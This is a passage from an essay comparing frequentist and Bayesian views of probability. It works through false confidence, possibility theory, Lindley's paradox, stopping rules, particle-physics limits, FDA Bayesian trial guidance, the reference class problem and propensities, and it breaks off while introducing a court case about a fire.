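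The satellite example has the same structure, but its hypothesis matters in practice. Two objects in orbit are about to pass each other, and their operators want to know whether they will collide. Suppose they collide if their centres come within 10 metres, and that tracking errors have a standard deviation of 100 metres in each of the two directions that matter. With a flat prior for their relative position, the probability of a collision is at most 0.5%, which it reaches when the estimated miss distance is zero. So even if the objects are on a collision course, the operators will always calculate a probability of at least 99.5% that they are safe. If the standard deviation rises to 1,000 metres, the maximum collision probability falls to 0.005%. Worse data therefore make the encounter look safer, an effect known as *probability dilution*.

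### What a Bayesian can reply

One reply is that the affected hypotheses are contrived. Nobody runs an experiment to find out whether θ is outside a tiny interval around 0.5, and if someone does take exact fairness seriously, a uniform prior is wrong for her. Suppose she gives θ = 0.5 a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining values. After seven heads in ten tosses, her probability that the coin is exactly fair is 0.56, so she isn't confident of the false hypothesis that θ is outside the interval. The theorem doesn't apply to her posterior because it has no density.

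Martin answers that the number of values a hypothesis covers doesn't determine whether it is true, so it shouldn't affect how reliable a method is. He also gives a less artificial example, about where a straight line through noisy data crosses zero. In 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard default prior tended to give relatively high probability to a false claim about the crossing point. But the line in the simulation was nearly flat, with a slope of 0.1 against errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each data set had only 25 points, so the crossing point would be hard to estimate with almost any method. Martin reports a conjecture that false confidence tends to arise for quantities like this one, a ratio of two parameters, but the exact cause is still unknown.

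A deeper reply is that the false confidence rate is the wrong test, because it measures what would happen over many data sets with θ fixed, whereas a Bayesian fixes the data and asks how probable each θ is. If operators handle many encounters, with true miss distances spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking errors, only about 0.5% of the encounters with an estimated miss of zero will end in a collision. In that case, the 0.5% is a correct frequency, which the restriction allows. A 1 in 200 chance of destroying a satellite may still justify moving it.

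This reply is convincing for satellites if the spread of true miss distances is known. It is much weaker for the found coin, or for any parameter without a population, because the flat prior then describes no frequency and its user can defend it only as an expression of her beliefs. The theorem is no objection to that defense if she really holds those beliefs, but if she chose the prior by default, hoping it would be neutral and reliable for every question, she wanted something impossible.

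### Possibility in place of probability

Martin's own proposal uses *possibility theory*, in which each value of θ gets a number from 0 to 1, and a hypothesis that covers many values gets the largest of their numbers instead of their total. As Martin (2026) puts it in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, possibility theory uses optimisation where probability theory uses integration. A hypothesis such as "θ is 0.5 or 0.7" now has a definite value, which fills the gap that Edwards and Royall left.

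For the coin, the method works like this:

1. Choose a value of θ. For each possible number of heads, divide its probability at that θ by its probability at whichever θ fits it best. The result, called the relative likelihood, measures how well that number of heads fits the chosen θ.
2. Find all the numbers of heads that fit the chosen θ no better than the observed seven, and add up their probabilities at that θ. The sum is the *possibility* of θ.
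3. The *upper value* of a hypothesis is the highest possibility of any θ it covers. Its *lower value* is 1 minus the upper value of its denial.

If θ is 0.5, seven heads fit exactly as well as three. The results that fit no better are therefore nought to three heads and seven to ten, which have a combined probability of 352/1,024, or 0.344. Here are the possibilities of four values:

| θ | Numbers of heads that fit no better than seven | Possibility |
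|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 and 7 to 10 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 3 and 7 to 10 | 0.344 |
| 0.7 | all | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 7 | 0.070 |

No θ below 0.5 has a possibility above 0.344, so the upper value of "θ is at most 0.5" is 0.344. The lower value of "θ is above 0.5" is therefore 0.656, and its upper value is 1 because it includes θ = 0.7, which fits the data perfectly. Before the tosses, complete ignorance meant an interval from 0 to 1. Afterward the interval is 0.656 to 1, so this method can learn from complete ignorance, while the interval credences described earlier cannot.

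As with interval credences, the two ends can serve as a buying price and a selling price. For a ticket that pays $1 if the coin favours heads, Martin would pay up to 65.6 cents and sell only for $1 or more. Nobody can make a Dutch book against such prices, and Martin sees no reason to name a single price when so little is known about the coin.

In return, the method controls false confidence. Whatever θ is, a false hypothesis gets a lower value above 1 − α with probability at most α. If the coin is fair, "θ is above 0.5" gets a lower value above 0.95 only after nine or ten heads, which happens 1.1% of the time. The claim that θ differs from 0.5 by more than 0.001, which had a posterior probability of 99.7% under the uniform prior, has a lower value of only about 0.656.

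The possibility of θ is what frequentists call a p-value, the probability of data that fit θ no better than the actual data do. Martin argues that frequentists already use his method without knowing it, and he teaches students to read a p-value as the plausibility of a hypothesis given the data. Every number in the calculation is a probability of tosses at a fixed θ, so the restriction permits all of it. But Martin calls the two ends "lower and upper probabilities" of the hypothesis, which the restriction would not permit.

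Oddly, removing the single value 0.5 from "θ is at most 0.5" lowers the upper value from 0.344 to 0.227, because three heads fit every θ just below 0.5 better than seven heads do. The ranking of results is also a choice. Martin's ranking treats very low numbers of heads as misfits for a fair coin, even though they don't suggest that the coin favours heads. If we rank by the number of heads alone, "θ is above 0.5" gets a lower value of 0.828, the same as its severity. But that ranking also makes θ = 1 fully possible after three tails, so it would be a poor general method.

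Caution also has a practical drawback. When the tracking error is 1,000 metres and the estimated miss distance is 2 kilometres, "the satellites will collide" has an upper value of about 0.14. An operator who moved a satellite whenever the upper value exceeded 0.05 would use a lot of fuel to avoid passes that were almost all harmless.

Martin doesn't expect statisticians to give up probability soon. In a 2026 paper, he offers them a compromise, a probability distribution derived from the possibilities, whose 95% intervals have 95% coverage. The distribution keeps only some of the original guarantees because the false confidence theorem applies to it, as it does to any distribution with a density.

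### Popper and Miller on inductive support

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) supports the case against probability with two older arguments from philosophy. In one, Karl Popper pointed out that if two hypotheses both imply the evidence, Bayes's theorem leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Suppose one hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that swans are white in the city of Raleigh and black everywhere else. No number of white swans in Raleigh will favour one over the other; that requires observing swans elsewhere. Popper called this result "shattering", but it is hard to see what else should happen, given that the two hypotheses make identical predictions about Raleigh. Likelihood and possibility do not separate them either, since the likelihood ratio is 1 and the possibility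 method gives both hypotheses the maximum value of 1.

The other argument, which Popper published with David Miller in 1983, is subtler. They split a hypothesis h into two statements that together are equivalent to it:

- "h or x", where x is the evidence. This follows logically from x.
- "h or not x". This does not follow from x, so Popper and Miller regard it as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence.

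They argue that if evidence x could give a hypothesis h genuine inductive support, it should raise the probability of "h or not x". But except in extreme cases, x lowers that probability. Before we see the evidence, the probability of "h or not x" is 1 − P(x) P(not h | x). Once we know x, it is 1 − P(not h | x), which is smaller because P(x) is less than 1.

A good test case is the bag in which 10% of the coins have θ = 0.8 and the rest are fair. Let h be "this coin is biased" and x be "it lands heads in seven of ten tosses".

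| Statement | Probability before the tosses | Probability after seven heads |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| h or x | 0.21 | 1 |
| h or not x | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The probability of h rises, but that of "h or not x" falls steeply. Popper and Miller concluded that all probabilistic support is really deductive. I. J. Good, Richard Jeffrey and others disputed this soon afterward. The table suggests one reason to doubt it. "The coin is biased or it won't land heads seven times" was probable at the start mainly because most sets of ten tosses don't give seven heads, and it became improbable when this set gave seven. That drop has little to do with whether seven heads are a sign of bias. The 16% is also a real frequency among rounds with seven heads, so anyone who bets on the coin should use it, whichever part of h the increase came from.

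Martin and colleagues set the counterarguments aside and show that the criticism does not apply to their method. After seven heads, they treat "h or not x" as equivalent to h. If h is "θ is above 0.5", then "h or not x" gets a lower value of 0.656, compared with 0 for h at the start. This is correct, but a method whose lower values all start at 0 can only raise them, so the increase is less impressive than it appears.

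They then apply the method to Laplace's problem of a run without failures. After ten heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting value is θ = 1, which would make the next head certain. Laplace's uniform prior gives a probability of 11/12, or 0.917, for another head, and a prior recommended by Jeffreys, which is the same as Fisher's even spread over the angle φ, gives 0.955. Martin and colleagues object that two priors meant to express ignorance shouldn't give different answers. Their own estimate, which usually falls between these two, is the number whose average squared error is smallest in the worst case the possibilities allow. It needs no prior, but it still depends on the decision to penalise squared errors and guard against the worst case. They concede that the numerical differences are small and defend the method on foundational grounds. They also admit that its starting point, knowing nothing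 at all about θ, is unrealistic.

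## How the two stances analyse the same tosses

Frequentists and Bayesians who analyse the same tosses sometimes draw opposite conclusions and sometimes give the same answer to two decimal places. Which happens depends mostly on what they ask and how much data they have.

### When to stop tossing

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. In 1976 Dennis Lindley and L. D. Phillips used this result to ask whether it matters why the tossing stopped. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (Yin and Shi, 2020) works through the calculations. A frequentist who wants to know whether the coin favours heads calculates a one-sided p-value, the probability that a fair coin would produce at least nine heads. That probability depends on which other results were possible.

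- If the plan was to toss twelve times, "at least this well" means nine or more heads in twelve. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 299 qualify, so the p-value is 0.073.
- If the plan was to stop at the third tail, it means nine or more heads before that tail. This happens when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails, as 67 of 2,048 sequences do, so the p-value is 0.033.

With the usual threshold of 5%, the frequentist rejects fairness under the second plan but not under the first. (For seven heads and three tails the p-values would be 0.17 and 0.09, so neither plan leads to rejection.)

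The likelihood is 220 θ^9 (1 − θ)^3 under the first plan and 55 θ^9 (1 − θ)^3 under the second, where fewer sequences are possible because the last toss has to be a tail. The two differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in Bayes's theorem. A Bayesian with a uniform prior therefore gives a probability of 0.954 to the claim that the coin favours heads, whichever plan the tosser had. This assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the plan, although it does under a rule of Jeffreys's that some objective Bayesians use.

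The *likelihood principle* generalises this indifference. It holds that, given a model, all the evidence the data provide about θ is in the likelihood function, so two results with proportional likelihoods are equally good evidence for any claim about θ. If two people record the same twelve tosses, one having planned to record twelve and the other to stop at the third tail, it is hard to see why only one should be entitled to reject fairness. If the tosser had no plan, or has forgotten it, there is no definite p-value.

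The principle doesn't make every stopping rule irrelevant. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) explains that a rule is "non-informative" when the decision to toss again depends on θ only through the results so far, though it may also depend on outside matters such as time or money. The rule then contributes only a factor without θ to the likelihood. If a friend stopped the tossing because he had secretly examined the coin and knew it was biased, his decision to stop would itself be evidence about θ.

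Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that the likelihood principle follows from two ideas many frequentists accept. One is that a summary that keeps all the information about θ can replace the full data. The other is that the analysis should depend only on the experiment actually performed, as in Cox's example of the two measuring instruments. Mayo denies that accepting this second idea commits anyone to the likelihood principle.

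The main frequentist reply is that stopping rules affect how often people are misled. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin up to 1,000 times, checks the results after every 100 tosses, and stops as soon as the two-sided p-value, which counts departures in either direction, drops below 5%. By the usual normal approximation, this person will call the fair coin biased about 19% of the time. With no upper limit on the number of tosses, they are certain to call it biased eventually. A reader who sees only the resulting tosses can't tell how many chances the tosser had to reach that verdict. So for a frequentist the stopping rule is part of the process, and anyone who reserves "probability" for a specified process must include the stopping rule in the specification.

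This has awkward results. *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments*, a guide for particle physicists, describes a physicist whose data would have been significant if he hadn't stopped halfway to calculate a p-value. After he takes more data, the result is significant, unless he was planning to take a third sample if the second one failed. Whether the result is significant then depends on a sample he never took.

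How badly optional stopping can mislead a Bayesian depends on the prior. Suppose she starts with even odds that the coin is exactly fair, and otherwise spreads her credence evenly over θ. If the coin is fair, the chance that the data ever favour bias by a factor of 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she tosses. This follows from Ville's inequality. Kager and Meester (2024), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, likewise find that tossing a fair coin until the number of heads is several standard deviations from its average is unlikely to produce a large likelihood ratio. The wait is usually long, and they show that the same deviation gives weaker evidence against fairness after more tosses.

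A Bayesian with only the uniform prior has no such protection. If she tosses a fair coin until she is 97.5% sure that it favours one particular side, she will eventually reach that certainty. She can answer that she never thought exact fairness possible, and that if biases really are spread evenly, at least 97.5% of the coins on which she stops will favour the side she names. That is true, but the 97.5% describes a population of coins, which the found coin doesn't have. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, which defends ignoring the stopping rule, calls the principle "hard to digest".

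### A test that rejects what a Bayesian believes

The two camps can also disagree when the stopping rule is not in dispute. Suppose a city records 98,451 births, 49,581 of them boys, and we treat each birth as a toss with probability θ of a boy. We want to know whether θ is exactly 0.5.

If θ = 0.5, the expected number of boys is 49,225.5, with a standard deviation of 157. The actual number is 2.27 standard deviations higher. The two-sided p-value is 0.023, so a frequentist testing at the 5% level rejects θ = 0.5.

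A Bayesian might start with even odds between "θ is exactly 0.5" and "θ is something else", and in the second case spread her probability evenly over the values from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.5, the probability of exactly 49,581 boys is about 1 in 5,100. Under the alternative, every number of boys from 0 to 98,451 is equally probable, so the probability is 1 in 98,452. The data are therefore about 19 times as probable under θ = 0.5, which raises her probability that θ is 0.5 from 50% to 95%.

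This is *Lindley's paradox*, which he published in 1957, although Jeffreys had described the facts in 1939. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, quotes Lindley's summary, that one can be 95% confident that θ differs from some value and yet have 95% belief that it equals that value. A formula in Kager and Meester's paper shows how this comes about. If the number of heads in n tosses is u standard deviations from what a fair coin would give on average, the likelihood ratio in favour of the evenly spread alternative is about

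√(π / 2n) × e^(u²/2)

The p-value depends almost entirely on u, but the likelihood ratio also depends on n. The more tosses there are, the smaller the departure from 0.5 that a given u represents, and the less of the alternative's spread lies anywhere near the data. Kager and Meester looked for results that come as close as possible to favouring neither hypothesis:

| Tosses | Heads | Two-sided p-value |
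|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 4,852 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 498,172 | 0.0003 |

The Bayesian regards the last result as neutral, while the frequentist would normally take it as strong evidence against a fair coin.

The 95% for the births depends heavily on the prior under the alternative. Spreading credence from 0 to 1 gives some of it to values such as 90% boys, which fit the data badly and so reduce the support for the alternative. Suppose the Bayesian instead assumes that if θ isn't 0.5, it lies somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51. The data then favour the alternative by 2.6 to 1, and the probability that θ is exactly 0.5 drops to 28%. Even a prior chosen after the fact to fit the data perfectly would only bring it down to 7%. So an apparently neutral prior can strongly affect the result, and a vaguer alternative makes the exact value look more probable.

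The limit of 7% is also a reason not to use p-values carelessly. Kager and Meester show that, unless the sample is small, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 can't correspond to a likelihood ratio above 7.5 for any alternative to a fixed value of θ. Someone who began with even odds should therefore still give the fixed value a probability of at least 12%, not the 5% that many people read into the p-value.

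Much of the conflict disappears when the question is one-sided. Yin and Shi ask only whether more than half of births are boys, using a smaller example with 28,298 boys among 56,099 births. With a uniform prior, which puts no special weight on 0.5, the posterior probability that θ is 0.5 or less is 0.018, the same as the one-sided p-value. For the larger set of births, both are 0.012. The two camps disagree about whether one exact value deserves half the prior probability. For births it hardly does, since in most populations slightly more boys than girls are born. Giving one value that much weight is more reasonable for a physicist who thinks that a new particle may not exist.

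Frequentists don't have to use a 5% threshold for every sample size, and Lindley himself noted that theory doesn't justify a fixed one. Frequentists can also report an interval, here from 0.5005 to 0.5067, which shows that any departure from 0.5 is tiny.

### How often the intervals are right

*Bayesian Flame* challenges Bayesians to match what confidence intervals can do for 100 unrelated quantities. To apply the challenge to coins, suppose someone tosses 100 coins ten times each and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each coin's bias. About 95 or more of the intervals will contain the true value, whatever the 100 biases are.

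A Bayesian's 95% interval is a range that has a 95% posterior probability of containing θ. If the coins come from a population whose biases follow her prior, on average 95% of her intervals contain the true θ. For an individual value of θ, the percentage can be much higher or lower. For example, a Beta(20, 20) prior suits someone who expects coins to be nearly fair. If all 100 coins have θ = 0.8, none of her intervals will contain it, because even ten heads in ten tosses gives an interval from 0.46 to 0.73.

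When her prior is right, the Bayesian gains precision in return for relying on it. After seven heads in ten tosses, her interval runs from 0.40 to 0.67, less than half the length of the confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.93. The confidence interval is longer because it has to cover the true θ as reliably for coins with θ = 0.9 as for nearly fair ones, even if coins that biased hardly exist.

In the comments on the post, a Bayesian replies that if the prior matches the way the quantities really arise, the intervals will be right at the stated rate. The post's writer agrees, but says that nobody knows a general way to invent such a prior. Another commenter suggests treating the quantities as exchangeable instead of independent. This would help a lot with the 100 coins, because about 800 heads in 1,000 tosses would soon show that the prior was wrong. It helps less with the challenge as posed,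 because the quantities are unrelated, and little can be inferred about the length of a beetle from the mass of a star.

A third commenter asks for a case where Bayesians fail "by Bayesian lights", since coverage is a frequentist idea. The example of the 100 coins comes close to being one. Before the tosses, the Bayesian would have expected about 95 of her intervals to contain the true biases. If someone later measured the biases precisely, she would find that none did. Her calculations were correct, but her prior was badly wrong, and Bayes's theorem does not prevent that.

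### A thousand tosses

With more data, the intervals usually come together. Here are 95% intervals for θ from ten tosses and from 1,000, with 70% heads each time:

| Method | 7 heads in 10 | 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson confidence interval | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Bayesian, Beta(20, 20) prior | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
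| Bayesian, Beta(5000, 5000) prior | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.53 |

After 1,000 tosses, the confidence interval and the interval from the uniform prior agree to two decimal places. The Beta(20, 20) prior moves the result by only 0.01, while the far narrower Beta(5000, 5000) prior still outweighs the data.

Lyons gives an example of data overwhelming the prior. Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured the mass of the Z boson as 91,188 MeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses), with an uncertainty of about 2 MeV. Any reasonable prior is practically flat over such a narrow range, so the choice of prior makes no difference. In the simplest problems, where errors are normal with a known spread and the quantity can take any value, a flat prior makes the Bayesian and frequentist intervals identical even for small samples. Lyons thinks this agreement is why many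 scientists can spend a lifetime measuring things without noticing that there are two schools.

Sosa and colleagues cite a general result behind this, a 1966 theorem by Hartigan. It shows that, under standard conditions, the coverage of a Bayesian interval approaches its stated probability as the sample grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. For coins the approach is less smooth, because the number of heads is always a whole number. A Bayesian with a lot of data therefore gets the frequentist guarantee with almost no extra work, as long as the prior isn't strong enough to outweigh the data.

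But more data doesn't make frequentists and Bayesians agree on every question. Lindley's paradox gets worse as the sample grows, because it concerns a single exact value that has its own prior probability. After a million tosses, a frequentist and a Bayesian could agree on an interval for θ to three decimal places and still disagree about whether the coin is exactly fair.

### Particle physics

Particle physicists mostly report frequentist results but accept some Bayesian ones. According to *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), a course written for them, Clopper–Pearson intervals are the field's standard for quantities that resemble a coin's bias, such as the share of particles a detector registers. The lectures advise calling a Bayesian interval a "confidence interval" only if its coverage is close to the stated level.

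Upper limits on rare signals have been more controversial. Suppose a detector should record an average of 3.5 background events during a run, plus an unknown average number s from a new particle, and it records none. The probability of no events is e^−(s + 3.5). The simplest 95% upper limit is the value of s at which this probability drops to 5%, which is −0.5. Since s cannot be negative, this limit must be wrong. The method is allowed to give wrong limits 5% of the time, but no physicist wants to publish one that is visibly wrong. A Bayesian with a flat prior over s ≥ 0 gets a limit of 3.0, regardless of the background.

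By 2002, the Particle Data Group, whose review physicists use as a reference, had accepted three methods for such problems. One is Bayesian. Another, by Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins, constructs a confidence interval by ranking possible results by likelihood ratio, and the interval never includes impossible values. The third, called CLs, divides the p-value for signal plus background by the probability that background alone would give a count at least as low. In this example CLs also gives 3.0. It is conservative by design, so its coverage is higher than the stated level.

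To claim a discovery, physicists usually require a result five standard deviations from what they would expect without the new particle, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. This threshold reduces the problem Lindley raised but doesn't remove it. At five standard deviations, the data are about 270,000 times as probable under the best possible alternative as under the null hypothesis. Yet by Kager and Meester's formula, if the number of heads in ten billion tosses were five standard deviations from what a fair coin should give, the data would favour an evenly spread alternative over a fair coin by only about 3 to 1. Kager and Meester add that it is essential to know how many experiments people did, and why.

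### Drug trials

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, issued the draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It is not binding, but it sets out what companies should agree with the agency in advance. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the guidance to mean that companies may use Bayesian methods but must justify their priors and criteria for success, and work out beforehand how the design would perform.

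In a frequentist trial, the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective must almost always be at most 2.5%. A Bayesian trial typically succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum is above a threshold c. The draft describes several ways to choose c, two of which correspond closely to the two stances.

One approach is to choose c so that the trial still meets the 2.5% limit. In the simplest case, with a flat prior and normally distributed results, c = 0.975 does this. If the company plans to look at the data several times and stop early for success, the limit applies to all the looks together, so c must be higher. The stopping rule then matters just as it does for a frequentist. The FDA suggests this approach for complicated designs that change as results come in, and for trials whose priors contain no real information.

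The other approach is to read the posterior probability directly as the probability that the drug works. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew beforehand, a posterior probability of 0.98 means a 0.02 probability that the drug doesn't work, and the agency can ask whether that is small enough. If the FDA agrees, such a trial need not meet the 2.5% limit.

Frequentists use "false positive rate" to mean the share of ineffective drugs that pass a trial, while Bayesians use it to mean the share of passing drugs that are ineffective. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 200 work, and the trials pass 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. Then 180 effective drugs and 20 ineffective ones pass, so the first rate is 2.5% and the second is 10%. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, complains that people control the first rate, mistakenly believing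 that they are controlling the chance of being wrong about a drug. The rates do differ, but calculating the 10% requires knowing that a fifth of the drugs work, and for a new kind of drug that share may be a guess.

For trials outside the 2.5% limit, the FDA therefore asks companies to run simulations. A company draws many possible drug effects from a "design prior", simulates a trial for each, and counts how often a conclusion of effectiveness is correct. It can calculate the average coverage of its intervals in the same way. The design prior can differ from the prior used in the final analysis, and the FDA wants companies to include pessimistic design priors. This addresses the weakness that the 100 coins exposed, because it shows how often the trial would mislead people if its prior were wrong.

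Before a large drug trial, companies often average its chance of success over a distribution for the drug's effect and call the result the "probability of success". Johnson, who works in drug development, considers the name a misnomer because the drug has one fixed effect, so the trial has one fixed chance of success, which the average only estimates.

The FDA has a more practical worry, that a strong prior could decide a trial's result before the trial starts. If a company tests a drug in children and gives the adult results full weight, the adult data alone would meet the usual criteria for success, and would often outweigh whatever the children's trial found. The draft recommends a prior centred on a similar benefit but with a wider spread, so that the children's results can still change the conclusion.

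## Single events and facts already settled

A drug trial gives a rate for a group of patients, but each patient wants to know his own chance. Von Mises thought nobody could tell him that. His example was Mr X, a 40-year-old man who had passed a medical examination and bought life insurance at the normal premium. Among men insured on those terms, the proportion who died in their forty-first year was 0.011. Yap, in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now*, quotes von Mises as calling it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X himself has a probability of 0.011 of dying in the coming year.

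### Mr X and the reference class

Von Mises's reason was that Mr X belongs to many groups with different death rates. Suppose that 110 of 10,000 insured men die within the year (1.1%). Among the 7,000 who are married, 56 die (0.8%), and among the 2,000 who smoke, 44 die (2.2%). Mr X is an insured, married smoker, so all three rates are correct for groups he belongs to.

The group in which we count is the *reference class*, and the difficulty of choosing one is the *reference class problem*. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help here, because neither the group of married men nor the group of smokers contains the other. We also can't work out the death rate for married smokers from the other rates. If there are 1,200 married smokers, between 0 and 44 of them could have died, so their death rate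 could be anywhere from 0 to 3.7%.

Von Mises considered adding more and more of Mr X's characteristics, and replied that this ends with a class containing only Mr X. A blogger objects in *von Mises* (2014) that other people could in principle fit the description of such a class, and that only a shortage of data stops us from narrowing it further. The objection is fair as a point about the definition, but the shortage is permanent. The ideal class would have a death rate that stayed the same however we divided it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that no finite amount of data can verify this, because it has to hold for every possible division. Finite data can't verify von Mises's randomness condition either.

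Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that Bayesians face the problem as well, even though their credence is about Mr X himself. Personal Bayesians who ask only for consistency do avoid it, but they also allow Mr X's doctor any credence between 0 and 1, which gives her no guidance. If they add that her credence should match known frequencies, they have to say which ones. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling the number a credence leaves open which objective facts should constrain it.

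A Bayesian can answer that the doctor should use everything she knows and so ask about married smokers. That is good advice, but without data on married smokers, her probability depends partly on her prior. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of death given that a man is insured is 0.011, the probability given that he is married is 0.008, and the two don't conflict. This removes the question of which number is true, though Hájek accepts that Mr X still has to decide which to rely on.

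An insurer doesn't have this problem, because it only needs the death rate for the whole group it insures. Under the restriction, that rate can still be called the probability that a man drawn at random from the group will die. Mr X can also use the rate as a guide, as long as he doesn't call it the probability that he will die.

### Propensities

Karl Popper wanted single trials to have objective probabilities. In the 1950s he imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the series is about 1/4, but the probability of a six on each fair throw is surely 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the conditions that produce a throw. He called it a *propensity*, a tendency of those conditions to give a certain result, which meant that even a single throw could have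 a probability.

On one of Popper's accounts, a die-throwing set-up has a propensity of 1/6 to produce a six if it would do so in about a sixth of many repetitions. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that this assumes a firm link between probabilities and frequencies that doesn't exist. A fair die could land six every time, so the definition would have to be that the die would *probably* show the right frequency, which makes it circular. Popper later attached propensities to the whole physical situation at the time. But a whole situation never recurs exactly, so nobody can measure its propensity by repetition, and that propensity may be only 0 or 1, as with a fully described coin toss.

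The philosopher Paul Humphreys made the best-known objection in 1985, arguing that propensities can't be probabilities because they don't run backwards in time. Suppose a photon leaving a lamp has a propensity of 0.5 to hit a half-silvered mirror, and a photon that hits the mirror has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through it. The propensity to hit the mirror and pass through is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A photon can't pass through without hitting the mirror, so its overall propensity to pass through is also 0.25.

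Humphreys says the propensity of the photon to hit the mirror, given that it passes through, is still 0.5, because passing through happens later and can't influence whether the photon hits. But by the definition of conditional probability, the propensity to do both would then be 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which contradicts the earlier figure of 0.25. The axioms require the conditional propensity to be 1, since every photon that passes through must have hit the mirror.

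The coin from the bag raises the same difficulty. Seven heads in ten tosses raise the probability that the coin is biased from 10% to 16%, but the tosses came after the draw and had no tendency to affect which coin was drawn.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* that a propensity always belongs to a set-up, such as the lamp and mirror together. Each combination of events has a probability in that set-up, and a conditional probability is just a ratio of two such probabilities. For the photon, this ratio is 0.25/0.25 = 1, and nothing has to act backwards in time. McCurdy (1996), in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities*, also argues that propensities fit the standard probability calculus. Mauricio Suárez concedes more in *Propensities and pragmatism*, keeping propensities but no longer identifying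 them with probabilities.

Schwarz's reply keeps the calculation valid, but the ratio no longer measures a tendency for something to happen. It also brings the propensity view close to restricting "probability" to repeatable processes, because a set-up that anyone can rebuild is a specified, repeatable process. Propensities may explain why the next toss has a probability, but they don't give Mr X one until someone decides which of his circumstances belong to the set-up, which is the reference class problem again.

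### The first astronaut on Mars

Lyons poses a harder case for frequentists by asking whether the first astronaut to set foot on Mars will return to Earth alive. There can only be one first astronaut, so a frequentist won't assign a probability. Lyons adds that the question is still interesting, especially to anyone chosen to go. A Bayesian will give a number and should be willing to bet on it.

Past flights offer several reference classes, but none closely matches a crewed return from Mars. All twelve people who have walked on the Moon came home, and the crew died on two of the space shuttle's 135 missions. No spacecraft has yet come back from the surface of Mars.

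Engineers can do better by dividing the mission into stages. Suppose tests suggest a success rate of 0.99 for the launch, 0.95 for the landing, 0.97 for the ascent from Mars and 0.98 for the return to Earth. If the stages fail independently, the astronaut's probability of surviving is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.89. The restriction rules this figure out if we describe the event as "the first landing", which can't happen twice, but may allow it if we describe the event as "a mission of this design", which could be repeated even if nobody ever flies another. A frequentist who accepts Fisher's imagined populations could therefore call 0.89 a probability within the engineers' model. The model could easily be wrong, since a fault in one shared computer would affect every stage and no test on Earth fully reproduces Mars.

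So the restriction forbids less here than Lyons's frequentist does. It requires someone to name the process, which usefully exposes the assumptions. But it rules out the 0.7 given by an experienced flight director who has seen the same tests, distrusts the model and can't say exactly why, even though her number may be the better guide.

### A far digit of π

Nobody has calculated the 10^100th decimal digit of π, and most people would give a credence of one in ten that it is a 7. The first million decimals of π contain 99,800 sevens. If we pick one of those million places at random, the probability of finding a 7 is 0.0998, and a frequentist will accept that probability because the picking is repeatable. But the 10^100th digit is a fixed fact, even more firmly fixed than a coin's bias, because it couldn't have been different. Even a proof that sevens make up exactly a tenth of all the digits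 would not give this single digit a frequency.

This case is a problem for the Bayesian too, because the digit is a matter of mathematics, like Fermat's Last Theorem, and the stricter axioms allow only a credence of 0 or 1. Savage noted in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply fully with his theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

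Ian Hacking responded the same year with a less demanding theory, in which a person need only respect the logical connections she has worked out. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, develops a related idea mathematically. It replaces the ban on Dutch books with a requirement that no betting strategy with limited computing power can make unlimited gains at limited risk. A reasoner who meets this requirement can assign a credence of about 0.1 to each possible value of a distant digit of π.

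These repairs make a credence of 0.1 about the digit of π defensible, but they weaken the argument that credences deserve the name "probability" because rational ones obey the axioms. The strict axioms forbid 0.1, even though it is the sensible credence.

### What caused a fire

English civil courts decide what happened in the past "on the balance of probabilities". In 2013 the Court of Appeal considered what that phrase means in a case about a fire. The fire had broken out in April 2005 at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes, where an electrical engineer called Michael Nulty was working alone. The council claimed £2 million, and Nulty's insurer disputed the cause.

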